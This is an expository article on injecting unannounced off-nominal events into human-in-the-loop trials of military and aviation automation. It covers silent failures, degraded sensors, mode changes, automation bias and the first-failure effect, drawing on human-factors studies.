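# Off-nominal event injection in human-in-the-loop trials of military automation

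## What it means to inject an off-nominal event into a trial

Off-nominal event injection is a technique for testing automation that people supervise. The testers build a routine scenario, make something in it go wrong without telling the participants, and record how the operators and the machine respond. For example, a crew at a ground station might supervise a surveillance drone that navigates by satellite signals, using a map that displays the position the drone computes from them. Twenty minutes into an uneventful flight, the testers make the displayed position drift from the true one, a few metres at a time. They choose when the drift starts and how fast it grows. No alarm sounds, because the drone's software cannot detect the error, but the camera picture still comes from the drone's true position, so anyone who compares it with the map can find the problem. The testers want to know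 whether anyone will make the comparison, how long it will take, and what the crew will do next.

Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, built a simulator that works in nearly this way. One operator supervises several drones. A map displays each drone's reported position, which a simulated attack may have falsified, while a camera feed shows the ground at its true position. Thirty-six people made 641 attempts to check a drone's location. They mostly compared the pattern of roads in the two views, and got 15% of those checks wrong. When they compared terrain or landmarks, the error rate was nearer 20%. The simulator prompted them to check, so these figures measure how well people can tell a false position from a true one when prompted. Measuring whether they would check unprompted requires an unannounced event.

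A human-in-the-loop trial is a test in which real operators work with the system, in a simulator or in the field. *Human-in-the-Loop Evaluations* (Silva-Martinez, Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes NASA's version, in which participants who represent the eventual users carry out planned tasks with representative hardware, software and procedures. It distinguishes a test from less formal evaluations. A test follows a script through a realistic scenario, has a minimum number of participants (typically five or ten), and yields mainly performance data such as response times and errors. A few engineers and crew members may learn a good deal by talking through part of a task, but their discussion can't show whether an operator would miss a failure, because they already know about it.

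One pass through a scenario is a run. All the runs of one participant or crew make up a session, and the trial is the whole test. (Many human-factors papers, confusingly, write "trial" for a single run.)

The words nominal and off-nominal come from aerospace. In *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, written at NASA's Ames Research Center, Foyle and Hooey (2003) call a scenario nominal when everything in it goes according to plan and procedure. Any departure is off-nominal, from the small deviations common in ordinary operations to the total failure of a system. An off-nominal event need not be a malfunction. In one of their experiments, an air traffic controller gave pilots a wrong taxi route. An injected event is an off-nominal event that testers cause on purpose, at a time and in a form they choose.

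Testers measure the performance of the joint system, which is the operators and the automation taken as one unit. In the drone case, it succeeds if the drone stays where it should be, whether software or a person catches the drift. Testers also look for brittleness, a sharp fall in its performance once conditions pass a certain difficulty. If crews catch nearly every drift above a certain speed and almost none below it, the joint system is brittle at that speed. A gradual decline would also be a weakness, but a less severe one.

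### Four kinds of test that resemble it

Software fault injection has the most similar name. Engineers corrupt the data inside a running program, or simulate a failed memory allocation or a lost network connection, and see whether the program carries on, degrades gracefully or crashes. No operator takes part. NASA describes the technique in its software engineering handbook as one form of robustness testing, beside "fuzz" testing, in which the engineers feed a program random and often invalid input. The handbook's guidance on off-nominal behaviour rests on a simple classification:

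| | In the requirements | Not in the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Good behaviour | Good surprise |
| Does not work | Defect | Bad surprise |

NASA's software guidance uses "off-nominal" to describe unexpected program behavior, such as a crash because nobody specified an error-handling routine. The term covers even welcome surprises, since an undocumented convenience for developers can become a security hole. In a human-in-the-loop trial, "off-nominal" instead describes what happens to the operators.

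The handbook also explains how to search for such behaviour automatically. A tool starts from a diagram of the program's permitted states, adds every transition the diagram leaves out, and tests each one. The program passes if it ignores the illegal input; if its state changes wrongly, the engineers have found a fault. Related tests of a NASA message system revealed that a program could receive the same message twice if it made two requests in quick succession. This kind of search depends on repeating a test from the same starting state. Engineers can do this a thousand times with software, but they cannot reset a crew, and the first failure an operator meets is unlike the later ones.

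A trial can have a person present and still test only the machine, not the joint system. *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, from the University of Texas wireless research group WNCG, describes a field test in which researchers on a hilltop half a mile away broadcast counterfeit GPS signals to a drone hovering at 50 feet. The signals made the drone appear to drift upwards, so the autopilot brought it down, and a safety pilot took manual control just before it hit the ground. The event is similar to the imagined crew's, but this trial tested the aircraft, and the pilot was there as a safeguard rather than a participant.

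Emergency training also exposes people to failures, but the trainee expects trouble and the instructor wants to improve the trainee's skills. A trial is meant to find out how operators respond with the skills they already have. The psychologist Annemarie Landman told PsyPost (2018) that a surprise requires the pilot to first make sense of what is happening, which scripted practice leaves out. Skills that pilots have practised only in predictable scenarios may therefore fail in a real emergency. (Landman calls such skills "brittle", a word that here describes only the person.) A crew's good marks in emergency training are thus weak evidence of how it would handle the drifting drone.

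In adversarial testing, an opponent adapts. In the mathematical half of their work, Elfar and colleagues model a drone's mission as a turn-based game between the drone, an attacker and chance. The attacker knows the drone's true position and responds to each of its moves. If the drone heads north, the attacker can only push it north-east or north-west or leave it alone, because a larger deviation would risk detection. An injected event can imitate the same attack, but testers fix it beforehand and give every crew the same one, so they can combine results across crews and estimate how often people miss it. An adaptive opponent gives each crew a different problem, which is better for finding the worst case but makes it harder to estimate a rate.

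Testers can also stress a crew through workload alone, with more drones, more targets or less time. Elfar and colleagues gave each participant one high-workload mission and one low-workload mission, and asked for location checks in both, so that workload and false positions varied separately. This separation is useful because overload may well make a crew miss a drift, but extra work never requires the crew to doubt automation that is right throughout.

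### Why the pair needs a test of its own

The case for off-nominal testing began with software. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made it in two 2001 papers and at greater length in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, a study of five spacecraft losses. Leveson argues that software specifications often describe normal behaviour well but are very incomplete about what the program should do in abnormal conditions. They rarely state what the program must not do, and some industry standards forbid such negative requirements.

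The probable fate of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates the gap. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines, but they typically also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, yet the software requirements did not mention it and the designers did not allow for it. Investigators believe that the software registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up. The components roughly met their specifications, but the combination failed. Leveson found the same pattern in most of the accidents.

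Later data point the same way. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* sorts 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, nearly all from aerospace. In 85% of them the software gave wrong output rather than stopping, and in 40% the cause was missing code. (Prokop calls a program that stops producing output "fail-silent", which is different from a silent failure in the sense of one that triggers no alarm.) The sample consists of well-documented incidents, and code was judged to be missing in hindsight, so the percentages don't show how often software fails in general. A simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped producing output, but wrong output may look normal, and then the person supervising the machine may be the only one who can catch it.

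Foyle and Hooey took Leveson's argument and put the operator inside the system under test. (They also worked out how to place off-nominal events among routine runs without spoiling the routine data.) The reasoning that leads from Leveson's point about components to a joint test has four premises:

1. A test of the automation alone has to assume an operator. The testers script the human inputs, or suppose that somebody will step in when an alarm sounds.
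2. A test of the operators alone has to assume a machine. Its displays are correct, or they are wrong in a way that the testers have announced or marked with an alarm.
3. In service, each half supplies the other's input. What the crew looks at depends on how the automation has been behaving, and what the automation does next depends on the crew's commands.
4. Some events create a combination that neither assumption covers, such as a plausible false display in front of a crew with no reason to doubt it.

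If all four hold, both tests can end in a pass and the pair can still fail. A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Let *a* be the share of events that set off an alarm, *r* the share of alarms that the crew handles correctly, and *n* the share of unalarmed events that the crew notices and handles unaided. The joint system then deals successfully with a share of events equal to

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *n*.

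Testing the automation gives an estimate of *a*, and drilling the operators on alarms gives an estimate of *r*, but neither gives an estimate of *n*. With invented values of 0.8 for *a* and 0.98 for *r*, the automation and operators together handle about 96% of events if *n* is 0.9 and about 83% if *n* is 0.25. By the third premise, *n* also depends on what the automation has led the crew to expect, so it is not a fixed trait of the crew.

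The first two premises follow from what a separate test is, and the third describes most supervised automation. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, which is supported by Prokop's 85% and by cases in which the human and automatic responses conflicted. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees performance and stress responses* recounts the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in New York State in 2009, when the crew pulled the stick back during a stall and overrode the automatic safety system. Foyle and Hooey saw a milder case in a taxiing simulation. A display that only the captain could see showed a wrong route, while a map both pilots could see showed the right one. A first officer ended up sharply telling the captain to communicate more, an exchange that a test of the display alone could not have produced.

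A good operator test can include an unannounced false display without using the real automation, and this is often cheaper. But such a test still examines the operator and the automation together, with a stand-in for the automation, and it is only as good as that stand-in. Leveson describes how engineers on the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996, used simulated output from the guidance unit in their overall simulations, although including the real unit was feasible and could have exposed the design error. Joint tests are also subject to Leveson's caution that after an accident it is always easy to name a test that would have caught the fault, but hard to show that anyone would have chosen it beforehand.

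### Whether people who expect a failure behave differently

Keeping the event secret from operators is inconvenient, and is useful only if forewarning would change their behavior. It may change how they monitor the automation before the event and how they respond once it has happened.

Foyle and Hooey focus mainly on the first. They describe two planned trials of alerting systems, one with an alert in every run and the other in about 90% of runs. The designers did not want to waste simulator time on uneventful runs, but a participant in such a trial is looking for failures and, in effect, helping to debug the system. They say that in taxiing studies, a pilot who met more than two or three aircraft cutting across their path in a day would start to anticipate them, and the task would change from ordinary taxiing to collision avoidance. This is their judgement as experienced experimenters, and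 they report no measured comparison to support it.

*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* summarises an experiment by Casner and colleagues in which eighteen pilots met an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less correctly when the event came as a surprise. The sample is small, and these pilots were flying an aircraft themselves rather than supervising one. Still, pilots have procedures for these events, so they cannot have done worse simply because they had no procedure to follow.

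Part of that deficit may be startle, the involuntary reaction to something sudden. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a study of simulated in-flight events, stronger startle was associated with slower responses to a secondary listening task, although the link disappeared when the researchers compared whole scenarios. The drifting drone's position slides by a few metres at a time, which is too gradual to startle the crew, so forewarning would have to work mainly by affecting where they look.

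Participants can also expect trouble in general without expecting a particular kind. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave thirty student pilots falsified navigation data with no alarm. The students had some reason to be suspicious, because a questionnaire before the flights asked how well they understood the risks of GPS, and all three flights contained an attack. Even so, they took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, from 42 seconds for the most advanced group to 52 for the beginners, and all of them appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. There was no forewarned group for comparison, so the size of any benefit from a warning is unknown. Testers have reason to record what participants suspected as well as when they reacted, since a crew can notice that something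 is wrong and still follow the procedure for a different fault.

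## Kinds of event: silent failures, degraded sensors, mode changes and the edge of the envelope

To score a run with an injected event, testers have to know when the event started, what signs of it the crew could have seen, and what a good crew would have done. The answers differ with the kind of event. Four kinds cover most of what testers plant:

- A silent failure is one that no alarm or message announces, so the crew must notice it from other signs.
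- A degraded sensor still supplies data, but the data are less accurate, less frequent or less complete than the automation needs.
- A mode change switches the automation from one way of operating to another when the crew did not order the switch or does not expect it.
- An edge-of-envelope event takes the system to the limit of the conditions its designers built it for, while every component still works.

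The labels overlap because "silent" describes how the crew finds out, while the other three describe what has changed. The drone whose displayed position drifts from its true position has a degraded sensor and is also failing silently. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that sorting failures into types directly helps prevent them, but thinks it could help testers identify hazards.

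### Silent failures

Suppose a drone crew has software that draws a box around every vehicle in the video. Testers switch off the detection and leave everything else running. They should start timing the crew's response when the first vehicle appears in plain view without a box, because until then the crew has nothing to notice. This may be minutes after the switch-off. The crew should report the vehicle, stop relying on the boxes and search the video by eye.

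This event is meant to expose complacency, the habit of checking too little on automation that has usually been right. But people may also miss a vehicle because it is hard to see, so testers need to know how often they find it without the software. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues that compared detection with and without automation. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while engine malfunctions occurred. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they looked after the engines themselves, and less than 40% when they supervised automation that did so.

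A silent failure can take work to build, because another part of the system may reveal it. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes how researchers handled this in a simulation of a NASA robotic arm. Participants practised for several hours with guidance that was always correct, then did seven runs. On the seventh, the target coordinates were wrong, and the researchers disabled the warning that normally sounded when the arm came near a hazard. People who steered by hand received the wrong coordinates, people with a guidance line saw a line that led into a table, and people who supervised an autopilot saw it follow that same line. The autopilot group did best on the routine runs and worst on the seventh.

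Disabling the warning kept the failure silent, but it also made two safeguards fail together, so the result applies to a rarer situation than faulty guidance alone.

### Degraded sensors

Testers degrade the drone's satellite navigation by corrupting the simulated signal before it reaches the autopilot and the map, while keeping the camera view accurate. They can add a fixed or growing error, noise, delay or gaps. If they altered only the map, the drone would still fly the correct route and the crew would face a faulty display, which is an easier problem.

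The onset needs some care when the error grows. Let the drift begin at time *t*₀ and grow at *v* metres per second, and let *d* be the smallest discrepancy that a person can see when comparing the map with the camera picture. The earliest moment at which anyone could detect the drift is then

*t*₀ + *d* / *v*.

If *d* is 60 metres, a drift of 2 metres per second becomes visible after 30 seconds, and a drift of half a metre per second after two minutes. Testers who time both crews from *t*₀ will record a 90-second difference caused by the drift rates rather than by the crews.

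The right response is to compare the map with the camera, stop using the satellite position, navigate by landmarks or another instrument, and warn anyone else who relies on the drone's reported position. The event exposes failures to cross-check and sometimes failures to diagnose the fault. In Durieux and colleagues' study, student pilots noticed that something was wrong but at first blamed the wrong equipment.

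The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that a trial that imitates only the last step of a sensor failure can leave out earlier evidence of the fault. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, point out that in both crashes the sensor reported a steep angle from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person who saw both facts would have concluded that the sensor was broken, but the pilots' instruments did not show the sensor's reading.

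The designers and test pilots had expected crews to recognise a fault in the trim system and follow its checklist. But the sensor failure also set off many other alarms and instrument errors, and the pilots were already dealing with those when MCAS began to act. A simulator run that only pushed the nose down would have left out those alarms and errors, and crews would probably have passed it.

### Mode changes

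A mode is a setting that determines what the automation is trying to do. Mode confusion occurs when the crew believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. The crew may then misread accurate instruments or give a command with an unintended effect.

In a military example, a crew has ordered a drone to keep its camera on a moving truck. The testers interrupt the data link for a few seconds. The drone's lost-link logic switches it from following the truck to circling, and it keeps circling after the link returns. A small label on the screen changes from "follow" to "hold", but no alarm sounds. The onset is the moment of the switch, which the software can log exactly, although the truck may take another minute to leave the picture. The crew can notice the change from the label and the drone's curving track. They should read the label, order the drone to follow the truck again,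 and find out why it stopped.

Testers could also force the switch directly, but that might create a transition the real system never makes. Triggering the real logic avoids this and shows whether the weakness is in the display, where the label may be too easy to miss, or in the crew's understanding of what a lost link does. Van Paassen and colleagues attribute mode confusion in cockpits to the large number of modes and the complicated conditions that govern automatic switches between them.

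The classic case is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401. On 29 December 1972, the crew broke off their approach to Miami because the light that confirms the nose wheel is down had not come on. They set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet over the Everglades and turned their attention to the light. Pressure on a control column probably released the altitude hold. The autopilot stayed on but now held the aircraft's attitude instead of its height, and the aircraft began a shallow descent. A chime sounded when it had dropped a few hundred feet, but nobody reacted. The aircraft flew into the swamp, killing about a hundred people.

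In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens lists the crash as a case of over-reliance on the autopilot. Gawron cites it as a case of tunnel vision, in which people focus on one problem and miss the others. Both descriptions fit, but they suggest different tests. Testers could check for over-reliance by releasing the altitude hold while the crew had little to do, but to check for tunnel vision they would first distract them with a failed light bulb.

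In an early simulator study, Vreuls and colleagues (1968), whose results Gawron summarises, measured how well pilots monitor an autopilot that has silently failed. The pilots supervised automatic landings in which the researchers introduced three kinds of failure. In one, the autopilot went passive, meaning it stopped controlling the aircraft without pushing it anywhere. In another, it steered slowly off course at a quarter of a degree per second. In the third, the mode that raises the nose just before touchdown failed to engage.

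Pilots missed 39 of the 216 passive failures (18%) and 5 of the 216 slow drifts (2%). Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect a passive failure and 7.2 seconds to detect a drift. A caution light reduced misses. Passive failures in pitch, which controls climb and descent, took longest to detect, and the change on Flight 401 also affected pitch. Some pilots who noticed a problem misidentified the failed axis, disconnected the wrong one, or disconnected the whole autopilot.

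A passive failure, though not strictly a mode change, presents the pilot with the same problem: the autopilot appears to be on but no longer does what the pilot is relying on it to do. Pilots watch their instruments most closely during landing, so these miss rates may underestimate how often pilots would miss a failure during the long, dull stretches of a surveillance flight.

One kind of event can cause another. Van Paassen and colleagues describe a fatal Turkish Airlines accident in which a faulty altimeter reading caused the automatic throttle to wrongly enter the mode for the last moments of a landing and reduce power, while the autopilot went on flying the aircraft. Testers who want to know whether a crew would catch such a chain of events should inject the faulty reading and let it trigger the mode change and power reduction.

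### The edge of the envelope

A system's envelope is the range of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For an edge-of-envelope event, testers change the environment and leave the automation as it is. Suppose developers trained vehicle-detection software on clear daylight images, and its specification sets a minimum visibility. The testers slowly thicken the simulated fog until visibility falls below that minimum. The crew sees no distinct start to the event, so the testers have to define its onset as the moment visibility crosses the limit.

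The signs are the fog itself and boxes that flicker or jump between objects. The crew should fly lower or switch to another camera if they can, and otherwise search by eye and report that the boxes are no longer reliable. If they carry on as before, they may not know the limit, or they may know it but not notice they have passed it. Experimenters can usually find out which in a short interview after the run.

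The limit in the specification may also be in the wrong place. Van Paassen and colleagues distinguish closed systems, such as a lift in its shaft, from open ones, such as a car in traffic. Designers can list almost everything a lift will meet, but they cannot do this for a car. A military drone also faces an enemy who may try to produce conditions nobody listed. Belcastro, in *Validation and Verification of Future Integrated Safety-Critical Systems Operating under Off-Nominal Conditions*, argues that testers therefore need to find the boundaries between safe and unsafe operation, not just show that a system works in a few selected conditions.

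Belcastro also notes that current autopilots often disengage in off-nominal conditions and return control to the pilot. An edge-of-envelope event can therefore cause a mode change when flying by hand is unusually hard. In loss-of-control accidents, off-nominal conditions act together more often than alone. A trial with one event is easier to interpret than a trial with a combination, but it resembles those accidents less.

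### Whether the automation is gone or wrong

Automation can fail by stopping or by producing wrong output, which human-factors researchers call "gone" and "wrong" failures. Either kind can be silent, but operators tend to notice when an aid has stopped. Sebok, Wickens and Sargent built this difference into a NASA tool that predicts how long astronauts will take to deal with automation failures (*Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*). The tool adds time to its prediction if a display keeps showing data from a failed sensor, but not if the display goes blank or shows a large X.

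They based the penalty partly on an experiment that compared the two cases directly. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had participants diagnose faults in a simulated environmental control process, some with an aid that advised them and a control group without one. The aid was perfect for several runs, so that participants came to depend on it. It then failed without warning, giving one group no advice and another incorrect advice.

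The aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload while it worked, but all three worsened when it failed. Participants took longer and were modestly less accurate when the advice was gone, and accuracy fell much further when the advice was wrong. This is probably because people without advice have to work the problem out themselves, which mainly takes more time, while people given wrong advice have no reason to try.

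Earlier comparisons of missing and incorrect advice had not held participants' expectation of an error constant. Wickens and colleagues did so by examining only the first failure, which came after the same run of perfect advice in both groups. Because each participant supplied only one observation of a failure, the experiment supports comparisons between groups but few conclusions about any individual.

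Wickens and colleagues attribute the harm from missing advice to complacency, and the harm from wrong advice to automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), hold instead that automation bias leads people both to fail to act when the aid is silent and to act on wrong advice. Because usage varies, a test report is clearer if it records what the aid and the crew did, and leaves the psychological label for later.

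People follow wrong advice much more often in some tasks than in others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

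Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a weaker tendency to follow advice. Their participants followed suggestions to manoeuvre left or right 75.3% of the time when the suggestions were correct and 56.6% when they were wrong, so they evidently caught some of the errors. Participants in both experiments saw many wrong suggestions and had a chance to become wary, so neither experiment shows how often people follow a first, unexpected wrong suggestion.

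Similarly, an alarm system can miss a real event or raise a false alarm when there is no event. Wickens and colleagues note that in research on alarms, false alarms have proved more troublesome than misses. This looks like the pattern with "wrong" and "gone", but wrong advice does damage because people believe it, while false alarms do damage mostly because people learn to disbelieve the next alarm.

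False alarms can also slow people down. In an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier that Gawron describes, 39 maritime students supervised a ship's automated systems. When some alarms were false, the students checked the systems more often but took longer to solve problems. A single injected false alarm tests whether a crew verifies what it hears, but repeated false alarms change how the crew behaves for the rest of the session.

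### Sudden and gradual onset

The speed of onset has a large effect on detection. Beringer and Harris (1997) gave 24 pilots four malfunctions in a simulator, and Gawron lists the range of times in which they first responded to or recognised each one:

| Malfunction | Fastest pilot (seconds) | Slowest pilot (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft rolls at 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.09 | 4.88 |
| Pitch control runs away, nose down | 3.6 | 15.8 |
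| Nose pitches at 0.2 degrees per second | 0.33 | 73.7 |
| Attitude indicator drifts slowly | 12.7 | 263 |

The slowest response to the drifting indicator took more than four minutes. The fastest response to the slow pitch failure took a third of a second. At 0.2 degrees per second, the nose had by then moved less than a tenth of a degree, which no pilot could have seen. That pilot was probably reacting to something else or acted by coincidence. Testers can exclude such responses by setting a minimum response time before the trial.

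Vreuls and colleagues found that pilots detected nearly all the slow drifts but missed almost a fifth of the passive failures, in which the autopilot did not push the aircraft in any direction. Slower failures are therefore not always harder to detect. A drift produces a growing error, whereas after a passive failure the aircraft may stay on course, with its instruments looking normal, until a gust disturbs it.

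The drifting attitude indicator also differs from the other three malfunctions in that they involve the aircraft itself doing something wrong and the instruments showing it. When the indicator drifts, the pilot has to compare it with other instruments and decide which to believe. This is generally harder than noticing something new, such as a warning light or a blank screen, which only requires looking in the right place. Elfar and colleagues' participants sometimes got such a comparison wrong even though the simulator prompted them to check the map against the camera.

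Two injected events with the same cause can differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. If a drone's satellite receiver fails, the crew may see the map go blank, but if the map keeps moving, they have to notice that it disagrees with other information.

### Errors that the crew could not have caught

Some errors leave no sign until the harm is done. An aid may have good data and a sound method and still be wrong, because the world is unpredictable. It may also process good data badly, in which case someone who looks at the data can catch the error.

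*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, compared these two sources of error in two online experiments with students. Participants advised a school whether to close because of snow, following a rule to close at six inches or more. An automated forecast gave a figure, and after each decision they learned how much snow had fallen. The forecast led to the correct decision 70% of the time for one group and 90% for another. Everyone did ten runs with the forecast alone and ten in which they also saw the raw data, a map and a set of icons for temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's direction.

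The experiments differed only in what the raw data matched. In the first, the data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as they would if the weather had been unpredictable. In the second, the data matched the snow that actually fell, as they would if the forecasting algorithm had miscalculated. A participant who read the icons correctly could therefore have caught every error in the second experiment but none in the first.

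| | Unpredictable weather | Faulty algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 208 | 163 |
| Included in the analysis | 202 | 161 |
| Effect of raw data on how often people followed the forecast | No clear effect | Followed it less |
| Effect of raw data on the accuracy of decisions | Less accurate | No clear effect |

With the faulty algorithm, the raw data made people more willing to disagree with the forecast, but they did not disagree at the right times, and their decisions were no better. Many found the icons confusing. Even so, 78% preferred the forecast with raw data in the first experiment and 84% in the second, and in both experiments more than half wrongly thought it was more accurate.

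People also followed the poorer forecast more often than its accuracy justified. It was right 70% of the time, but they followed it in about 85% of runs in the first experiment and 82% in the second. Their average estimate of its error rate was 32% in both experiments, close to the true 30%, so they were not simply unaware of its errors.

Short compared the experiments directly and found no significant difference in how often people followed the forecast (*p* = .33) or in how accurate they were (*p* = .07). The source of the error thus had less effect than one might expect, at least when the evidence was hard to read. In the 90% condition, the one error was a false alarm on the second run when people saw no raw data and a miss on the fifth run when they did, so the design confounds the effect of seeing the data with the kind and timing of the error. Because errors were frequent and participants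 saw every outcome, the results apply more to ordinary unreliability than to rare surprises.

A clearer display can do better. Wickens describes experiments in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that avoided one aircraft but created a conflict with another. The failure harmed performance much less among the half of participants whose display showed the aircraft's heights from the side, which the ordinary radar picture did not. Extra information may have helped here and not in the snowfall case because two aircraft shown at the same height are easier to interpret than four icons whose relation to snowfall is unexplained.

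Testers can check whether an event is detectable before a trial by telling a few experienced operators about it and asking them to find it. If these operators can't find it, a crew's failure to notice the event during the trial doesn't measure the crew's vigilance.

### Bad weather and correct surprises

Bad weather is hard to classify when the specification covers it. Belcastro counts poor visibility, icing, turbulence and wind shear as off-nominal conditions. But the US rule for transport aircraft that she quotes requires equipment to work under "any foreseeable operating condition", and all four are foreseeable.

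Separating the plan from the specification resolves the conflict. A strong crosswind that the crew has planned for is nominal in Foyle and Hooey's sense. If the same crosswind is not forecast and forces a change of route, it is off-nominal, even though every machine on board is working within its limits. The specification helps in interpreting a bad result. If the detection software fails in fog that its specification covers, the software is at fault. If the fog is thicker than that, the interesting question is why the crew kept relying on the software.

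In the other case, the automation acts correctly but surprises the crew. Wickens counts this as an automation failure, alongside hardware and software faults, because the automation does not perform as the person expects. Operators may well agree, since van Paassen and colleagues observe that operators regard any loss of the automation's support as a failure, whatever an engineer would call it.

Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), argue that definitions of automation failure can be too broad or too narrow, and that either fault makes it harder to explain how people respond. If every surprise counted as a failure, whether the same software had failed could depend on whether the crew had read the manual. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), focuses instead on the display, which should make the automation's state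 and behaviour clear both when it fails and when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident.

In a trial, if the automation does something by itself that departs from the crew's plan, it seems best to call the action off-nominal rather than a failure. The distinction affects the scoring, because the right response may be to leave the automation alone. For example, if a drone climbs by itself to avoid a ridge that the crew has not seen, a crew that overrides the climb will fly it into the ridge. If testers inject only failures, a crew that overrides the automation at every surprise will get a perfect score. Mixing in a few unexpected but correct actions would reveal this habit.

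## Why the first failure is different

People tend to respond worse to the first automation failure they experience than to later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Suppose a drone crew has flown five missions without a fault when the drone's position on the map starts to drift, and nobody notices until the drone is lost. Two missions later the position drifts again, and the crew catches it within a minute. The fault and the display are the same, so the improvement probably comes from something the crew learned or did differently after the first drift.

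Testers usually care more about how operators respond to the first failure than to later ones. An operator may work for years without meeting a serious automation failure, and when one happens, it is likely to be the first of its kind that the operator has seen. An average over ten failures per crew therefore describes crews with far more experience of failure than most crews in service.

### Four possible causes

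The simplest explanation is that the crew considers a failure unlikely. A crew that has never seen the map go wrong has little reason to suspect it. If the map doesn't match the camera picture, the crew may blame its own map-reading.

A crew may also monitor less. Comparing the map with the camera takes effort, has never revealed anything, and competes with other work. Wickens describes a model of where operators look that links monitoring to expectation. It gives each part of the workplace a score,

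*S* − *F* + *X* + *V*,

where *S* is how conspicuous that part is, *F* is the effort of looking there, *X* is how strongly the operator expects something to happen there, and *V* is the value of the task it serves. Operators look most often at the parts with the highest scores. A failure raises *X* for the display that revealed it, so the model predicts more checking afterwards. But a crew that fully expects failures may still not check if the camera screen is across the room or another task seems more important.

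The crew may also have lost track of what the automation is doing. Researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what it means. People remember their own actions better than actions they only watched, so a crew that lets the autopilot navigate has a vaguer idea of where the drone should be than a crew that steers.

Finally, unused skills fade. A crew that has not navigated by landmarks for months may notice the drift immediately and still get lost.

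These causes make different predictions about a second failure that comes soon after the first:

| Cause | Where the crew loses time | Response to the second failure |
|---|---|---|
| Low expectation | Noticing the problem and believing it | Much better |
| Reduced monitoring | Noticing the problem | Better for as long as the crew keeps checking more |
| Loss of awareness | Working out what is wrong | Little better while the automation does the same share of the work |
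| Lost manual skill | Taking over | Little better, apart from the practice gained the first time |

Only low expectation and reduced monitoring predict a marked first-failure effect. Loss of awareness and loss of skill predict a poor response to every failure, so if each crew experiences only one failure, the outcome alone cannot distinguish these two explanations from the first two. Recording separate times for noticing, diagnosing and taking over helps to distinguish them. The predictions also assume that the crew knew about the first failure, because a crew that missed it and was never told could not have learned from it.

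### Early experiments with rare failures

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, gave 40 university students a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft on two flight paths. For two hours, the students looked for pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Half of them had a computer aid that announced such pairs, but it missed one about 15 minutes into the session and another near the end. The other half searched for the same pairs unaided. The average detection times were:

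| | First failure of the aid | Second failure of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Students without it | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The groups differed significantly on the first failure but not on the second. The gap closed because the unaided students slowed down by 9.8 seconds, probably from fatigue, while the aided students hardly improved. There may still have been a first-failure effect. If the aided students had slowed down as much, they would have taken 38 seconds on the second failure, so their experience of the first may have saved them about 12 seconds. Or they may have tired less, because the aid had done most of the searching for them.

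By miss rate, however, the second failure was harder than the first for both groups. Every student found the first pair, but five of the 20 aided students and four of the 20 unaided students missed the second. Each pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, and the recorded times vary too little to include any 90-second values, so the average times for the second failure must cover only the students who noticed it.

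Thackray and Touchstone had expected the opposite pattern, in which reliance on the aid grew over the session and the gap widened. They point out that they had told the aided students the aid would miss some pairs and that catching these was an important part of the job. The aid had given only a handful of alerts before its first failure, so people can evidently come to rely on an aid within minutes. Thackray and Touchstone thought answers for systems that fail very rarely might require lengthy field studies or highly realistic simulations with infrequent injected failures.

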